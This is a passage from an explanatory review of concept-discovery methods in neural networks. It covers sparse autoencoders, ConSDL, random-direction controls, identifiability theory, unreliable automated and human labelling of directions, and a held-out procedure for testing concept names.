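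Curved concepts could also produce such differences. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) shows that language models arrange some concepts along curves or surfaces, with the days of the week forming a loop. Suppose a concept occupies a circle. One run might place four vectors at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Either set can represent every point on the circle with at most two positive coefficients, but the best match between vectors from the two runs has a cosine similarity of only 0.71. Both sets describe the circle equally well, but it would be a mistake to read each vector as a separate concept.

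### Making sparse methods more consistent

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trace part of the inconsistency to the encoder, which has to compute the coefficients in a single step and may not find the best ones for the current dictionary. In one synthetic test, they kept a trained SAE's dictionary fixed and optimised the coefficients separately for each input. This raised the correlation with the true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98.

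Their method, ConSDL, therefore has no encoder. It repeats three steps:

1. For each input, find a small set of non-negative coefficients that reconstructs the activation well.
2. Keep the vectors with nonzero coefficients and refit the coefficients without the sparsity penalty, which makes them too small.
3. Update the dictionary, with a penalty on very similar vectors that are active for the same input.

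On activations from two vision models and two language models, matched vectors from different ConSDL runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. This is 17.6% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The coefficients improved more, by 13.3% over the best SAE. ConSDL needs more computation, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small models.

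High consistency between runs can partly reflect repetition, because a direction that appears many times in a dictionary is easier to match in another run. When the researchers removed the penalty in the third step, the similarity between runs for the vision model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but the number of near-duplicates in the dictionary rose from one to 5,564.

Training runs that produce consistent vectors can also split a concept more finely than an analyst expects. A standard SAE had one vector for beer bottles in CLIP, while ConSDL had five related ones, for features such as bottle necks and bubbles. With a dictionary four times as large and more active vectors per input, ConSDL had six vectors for golden retrievers instead of one, including vectors for fur, tails and puppies. Repeating the training with the same settings wouldn't reveal that the split depends on them.

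### SAEs compared with random directions

An SAE may produce readable concepts that are not the ones the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested this on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were mainly the most common ones, so a dictionary that reconstructs activations well may still lack the rare shortcut an auditor is looking for.

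TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but in the synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, it failed at the larger dictionary sizes even under that condition. Success in one synthetic setting is therefore weak evidence for success in another, and nobody knows which setting real activations resemble.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding some of their parts at or near random values:

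| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Concept vectors kept near random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability, rated by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a labelled concept with one vector | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results may be less damaging than they look, because the vectors in the right column were not purely random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it could turn by up to 37°. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random vectors in a layer with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

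Completely fixed random vectors are a stricter comparison, and they did worse on some measures. Explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for changing single facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. But at one sparsity level, they were just as good at finding a labelled concept, with an accuracy of 0.70. Among 73,728 vectors, one is likely to match almost any label fairly well, so finding a vector for a known concept is weak evidence that training found the concept, unless random vectors do clearly worse. The same control would be useful for the object classes in DINOv3.

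### When activations determine the concepts

A method can only recover the true concept vectors reliably if the activations rule out all the alternatives. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if they do. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general way to prove identifiability and use it to derive a classic result about sparse concepts. The result has four assumptions:

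- Every activation is exactly Cz, where C is a fixed matrix of concept vectors and z holds the amounts of the concepts. There is no noise.
- At most s of the amounts are nonzero.
- All combinations of s concepts can occur, and their amounts vary continuously without being confined to special values.
- Any 2s of the concept vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

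If two models satisfy these assumptions and produce the same distribution of activations, their concept vectors are the same, apart from their order and scale. The scale can be negative, so their signs can also differ.

The number 2s comes from comparing two explanations of one activation. If Cz = Cz′, then C(z − z′) = 0. Both z and z′ have at most s nonzero entries, so their difference has at most 2s. Since any 2s concept vectors are independent, z = z′. So the amounts are unique once we know the vectors. Proving that the vectors themselves are unique also requires the variety of combinations in the third assumption.

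Real networks may violate several of these assumptions. If darkness and jack-o'-lanterns always occur together, some combinations of concepts are missing. A concept that forms a circle isn't a single direction. The theorem also applies to the complete distribution of activations, but an analyst has only a sample.

The ordinary SAE doesn't enforce the fourth assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Squires and Ravikumar note that an analyst can check the learned vectors afterwards. It is sufficient for every pair of vectors to have an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2s − 1), which is about 0.026 for s = 20. The five beer-related vectors in CLIP have pairwise similarities of about 0.5, so they fail this check. They might still be independent, but proving independence for every set of 2s vectors is impractical in a large dictionary.

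### Repeatable but wrong

Identifiability means that the activations determine the concept vectors, but an algorithm can still fail to find them. Suppose every image contains either concept A or concept B in varying amounts, so that s = 1. The activations then lie along two lines, and the theorem guarantees that the directions of these lines are the only possible concept vectors. But the SVD can't return both directions unless the lines are perpendicular. When the two concepts are equally strong and common, it always returns the mixed direction (0.89, 0.45), and adding more images of the same kind makes this answer more stable but not more accurate.

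Two analysts who use the same fixed random dictionary get identical concept vectors, although neither has learned anything about the network.

Agreement between runs is more informative when the runs could have produced different results. In synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, methods whose dictionaries agreed more across random starting weights also recovered the true vectors better, with a correlation of 0.90. They recommend consistency as an additional measure for real networks, where nobody knows the true concepts, but warn that it doesn't prove the concepts are correct. All their synthetic activations were sparse sums of fixed directions, as the methods assume. If a real network stores a concept in another form, several runs could produce the same wrong description of it.

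## Choices that stay with the analyst after automatic discovery

A method that returns the same vectors every time still depends on settings that someone chose. The table shows who or what makes the main choices in each method.

| Method | Data | Layer | Number of concepts | Ranking | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen CAVs | The analyst picks the examples, the negative set and the class's images | The analyst | The length of the analyst's list | TCAV scores | The analyst, in advance |
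| ACE | The analyst picks photographs of a class, and an algorithm cuts them up | The analyst | A preset k, minus the clusters that fail fixed thresholds | TCAV scores | A person, from the segments |
| SVD with clustering | The analyst picks a sample of images | The analyst | A preset number of directions per class, which a distance threshold may split | A score from gradients and activations, compared across classes | A person, from the top images |
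| Weight SVD | None to find the directions | The analyst | The rank of the weight matrix | Singular values, or a language model's ratings for a task | An algorithm, from a concept pool the analyst supplies |
| SAEs | The analyst picks the training inputs | The analyst | A preset dictionary size | Depends on the purpose, for example how well a direction predicts a label | Usually a language model, from the top examples |

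The analyst picks the layer for every method in the table. Only weight SVD finds its directions without a probe dataset. Graziani and colleagues call dependence on input data a main limitation of SVD with clustering, and add that having human participants judge the concepts makes the evaluation somewhat subjective.

When an analyst names a vector after finding it, a wrong name doesn't change the vector, but people still base their conclusions on the name. The same problem arises in networks that learn their own concepts during training. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, note that users have to work out what such concepts mean. They consider these networks less trustworthy than ones trained with concept labels, because nobody controls which concepts they learn.

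### Naming a direction from its strongest examples

An analyst usually names a direction after what the ten or twenty inputs with the strongest responses have in common. The analyst might choose a different name after looking at inputs with weaker responses or at another dataset.

The name an analyst gives a discovered direction can depend on which texts they choose to examine. Suppose a layer of a language model has two neurons, one for songs and one for dates, and a discovered direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). In a collection of questions, those about songs have the activation (5, 0) and a coefficient of 3.0 along v. In an encyclopaedia, sentences with dates have the activation (0, 4) and a coefficient of 3.2. If everything else has a coefficient below 1, an analyst using the questions will name the direction "songs", and one using the encyclopaedia will name it "dates". Both names are wrong,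 because the direction mixes the two. Neither analyst can detect the mistake from the size of the coefficients, since both are about equally high.

### One neuron in four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this problem in BERT, an early language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, taken from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and a collection of novels. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the final layer, then looked at the sentences that activated a given neuron most.

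For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. An analyst with only one of these collections could have named the neuron confidently.

To test how common this is, the researchers showed two annotators sets of ten sentences and had them look for a pattern in each set. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction, and some were random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a set was a top ten or a random sample.

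| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, so being able to name a direction is poor evidence that the network uses it to represent a concept. The samples are small, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. The true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by about 20 percentage points, but the contrast with random sentences is too large to be due to chance.

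Bolukbasi and colleagues also found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. It is unclear how many neurons this average covers, because the published results include only one set of sentences for each of the 25 neurons.

They attribute the illusion partly to the data. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, so the collections occupy different regions of the latent space. Within each region, neighbouring sentences tend to have similar meanings. The top ten sentences in any direction often come from one neighbourhood, so they resemble each other.

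Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions. Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion, since the most distant 1% of the Quora questions accounted for 48% of all top activations. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10%.

Some directions keep their meaning across collections. The researchers sorted the sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, it did for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. The frequency changed steadily in the same direction in all four collections for only 1.6% of the pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, but a test on one collection would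 greatly overstate how many neurons track a word in general.

BERT is an old model, and these experiments used neurons and random directions, not automatically discovered ones. The scene classifier's neurons got different labels when the probe dataset changed, which suggests that image networks have a similar problem.

### How accurate the labels are

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of directions, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another test them. The second model reads a label and predicts which of a set of texts activate the direction. *Recall* is the share of activating texts that fit the label, and *precision* is the share of fitting texts that activate the direction.

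*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. Suppose there are six pictures of animals, and the neuron responds to two dogs and a cat but not to three wild animals:

| Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% |

A test that measures only recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a direction that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every "stop" still scored highly. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), asking a model to write new texts from a label reveals labels that are too broad, while asking it to recognise activating texts reveals those that are too narrow.

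De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, tested labels on weak activations as well as strong ones. They used 512 directions from an SAE for the language model Qwen3.6-27B. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote each label from the 16 passages that activated the direction most. The researchers then tested each label on 40 passages from a separate collection: 20 that activated the direction, spread over four levels of strength where possible, ten that did not activate it at all, and ten that fell just short of the threshold.

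With these labels, the testing model recognised 71% of the activating passages. It recognised 38% when the labels came from texts that another model had written to activate the direction as strongly as possible. The labels from generated texts led to fewer false alarms but were too narrow. The researchers suspect that the generated texts were too similar, but choosing a more varied selection did not close the gap.

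Showing the labelling model weaker examples may help. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), a language model wrote labels from 40 examples, four from each of ten levels of activation. Transcoders are networks similar to SAEs, but they predict a later layer's activations. At low levels, their labels remained more accurate than those for SAEs. The method used to find a direction therefore also affects how well its name fits the weak responses.

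Intruder tests can also cover the whole range of activations. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this for a protein model, with up to six trials for each tenth of a direction's activation range. Scores were significantly better than chance for 61 of 141 directions.

Sometimes a label describes the examples well, but the direction doesn't respond to other inputs that fit the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a direction and had it write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 directions with labels that scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. To check that the new texts matched the originals, annotators compared them without knowing where the texts came from. They judged 83% of the new texts that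 activated a direction to be indistinguishable from the originals, and 79% of those that didn't.

Only about 6% of the well-labelled directions had this problem, but the researchers had already excluded most directions, including rare ones and those that stopped responding to shortened texts. The problem matters most in an audit. If a direction named "harmful requests" misses half of the harmful requests, a low coefficient doesn't mean a request is harmless.

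Human judgement also has problems. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) evaluated machine-written labels for 16,384 SAE directions. Three experts each spent about two hours checking labels and gave final verdicts on 85 to 106 directions, and a classifier extended these verdicts to the rest. By this count, 45 to 51% of the directions had accurate labels, and most of the others responded to inputs with no clear pattern.

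These percentages are uncertain because almost all the verdicts came from the classifier. One of the researchers had judged 233 directions more carefully, with the help of a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those judgments, the experts' verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29.

The machine-written labels also influenced the experts. One expert read the suggested label "missing" before looking at the examples, searched for that pattern, found few matches and rejected the label. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. Annotators should therefore look at the examples before they see a suggested name, which follows Rosenthal's advice to keep the people who collect data from learning the hypothesis.

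Choosing directions by their label scores is also unreliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 SAE directions in each of two language models while varying the texts, the sample of examples, the labelling model and the wording. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. For three of the four scores tested, the ten highest-scoring directions from one random sample overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict. The average score was much more stable, so a published average can hide this problem.

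Labels for images raise the same questions. In *ConceptScope*, GPT-4o names each SAE direction from the images that activate it most. The method doesn't use these names in its next step, which separates concepts that define a class from those that merely accompany it. The directions predicted labelled properties in six datasets fairly well, with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.72. This is evidence for the directions rather than their names, because the researchers used labelled images to match directions to properties. But users rely on the names to decide what to fix. For instance, the method linked the ImageNet class "bridegroom" to an "East Asian cultural" context, but the direction might respond to something more specific, such as a style of dress.

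### Unknown and known concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are best at finding unknown concepts and less suited to acting on known ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept will answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not know that it makes people click on headlines.

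Peng and colleagues cite two large comparisons in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did poorly on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to detect specified concepts in 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE coefficients did no better than those that used the original activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than the SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the SAE at making a model write about a given concept. Peng and colleagues think the detection results are unsurprising, because an SAE computes its coefficients from the activations and so can't add information.

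Their evidence for discovery includes a study by Movva and colleagues, who looked for concepts that predict how many people engage with a headline. They trained an SAE on representations of the texts, selected the directions that predicted engagement, and had a language model name them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

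Lindsey and colleagues examined a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a direction for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model planned the rhyme. Experiments that changed the activations supported this. A researcher with a fixed list of concepts would probably not have thought to test for "rabbit" at that point.

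These results show that SAEs can find useful concepts, but not that they do so better than SVD or clustering, which Peng and colleagues do not list among the alternatives. The headline study and the paper that cites it also share an author, Movva.

Peng and colleagues discuss two objections. Some researchers may think the most important problems involve known concepts, and others may find the division too strict because newer methods improve the results on known concepts. A more serious difficulty is that a discovered concept becomes a known one once it has a name. To find out whether a network uses the concept, the analyst then has to detect it or change it, and SAEs did worse at both tasks.

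Peng and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that once researchers know surprise may matter, they can label the headlines themselves and test the idea without the SAE. This works because the question is about headlines. Labels on the inputs are not enough to show what happens inside a network, and a direction that misses many examples of a concept can mislead. For instance, removing the direction may leave much of the concept in place, so the output might hardly change even if the concept is important. An analyst can still get the idea from an SAE and test it with another method, such as a CAV or edited inputs.

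### Discovering on one part of the data and testing on another

An analyst can use a two-stage procedure to test the name given to a discovered direction on images that weren't used to choose that name. For example, in a network that classifies skin lesions, the photographs with the highest coefficients along a direction might all show a ruler.

1. Before the search, divide the photographs into two parts by patient, so that no lesion appears in both.
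2. Choose the layer, the settings and the direction using only the first part.
3. Look at photographs from the whole range of coefficients, and write down a name and its rivals. Here the name is "ruler". A rival is "clinic A", because most of the rulers come from there.
4. Write down a prediction with a cutoff and a pass mark. For example, at least 80% of the photographs with a ruler should lie above the cutoff, and at most 20% of those without one, whichever clinic they come from.
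5. Have people who haven't seen the coefficients mark the rulers in the second part. Then assemble a contrast set for which the rival names predict different results.
6. Compute the coefficients and report the result even if the prediction fails.

These might be the results for a contrast set of 400 photographs:

| Photographs | Number | Above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler, clinic A | 100 | 90 |
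| Ruler, other clinics | 100 | 30 |
| No ruler, clinic A | 100 | 70 |
| No ruler, other clinics | 100 | 5 |

If the analyst had tested only the first and last groups, the name "ruler" would have been right for 185 of 200 photographs. The other two groups show that it is wrong. A ruler raises the share above the cutoff by 20 to 25 percentage points, while clinic A raises it by 60 to 65. The analyst can now propose "clinic A", but needs new photographs to test that name because it came from the second part.

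A fair evaluation of automated labelling also needs data that the labelling system hasn't used. *SAGE* (2025), for example, describes a system that repeatedly tests and revises several explanations of a direction, so the test results shape the final label.

Randomly splitting one dataset is often not enough. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had split the Quora questions in half, the top sentences for neuron 221 in both halves would probably have been about songs. The second stage should therefore include inputs from another source.

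For language models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar design. It takes examples for writing labels from one set of articles and examples for testing them from another, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. Both sets of examples include weak activations. The test also includes harder contrast examples, which activate a similar direction but not the one being labeled. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's. An analyst could also have a model write new sentences from the label alone, as in *SAEExplainer* (2026), and check whether they activate the direction.

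The test set has to be large enough to give a clear answer. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), GPT-5 used a label to predict how strongly a direction would respond to 24 held-out cases. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual activations, but with only 24 cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.85. Testing many directions also requires a stricter significance level. If an analyst tests 100 wrong names at the usual 5% level, about five will pass by chance. Testing each name at the 0.05% level keeps the chance of even one false success below 5%.

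Passing the test supports the name but doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept. That requires a second prediction, also fixed in advance. For example, the analyst might predict that digitally removing the ruler from a photograph lowers the melanoma score. Removing a similar-sized patch of skin for comparison would show how much of the change is due to the editing.

### Biases that the test removes and biases that remain

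The procedure prevents the analyst from testing a name on the images that suggested it, and makes it harder to adjust the name after seeing the results or to report only the successes. The analyst can use weakly activating examples to detect a name that is too narrow and contrast examples to detect one that is too broad. If the people who mark the concept don't know the coefficients, their expectations about the direction can't influence the marks.

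If the analyst's choice of photographs, layer or ranking kept a direction from being found, the second stage can't test it. Names are also limited to what people or language models can put into words. The ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero were hard to describe, so a test that starts from a written name would have worked badly for those ideas. Using different language models to write and test labels helps only if the models don't make the same mistakes.

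The contrast set brings back the original problem with user-defined concepts, because the analyst has to think of the rival explanations. In the example, the analyst knew which clinic each photograph came from and suspected that the clinic mattered. If the direction had responded instead to a camera that only clinic A used, the name "clinic A" would still have passed every test in the contrast set.
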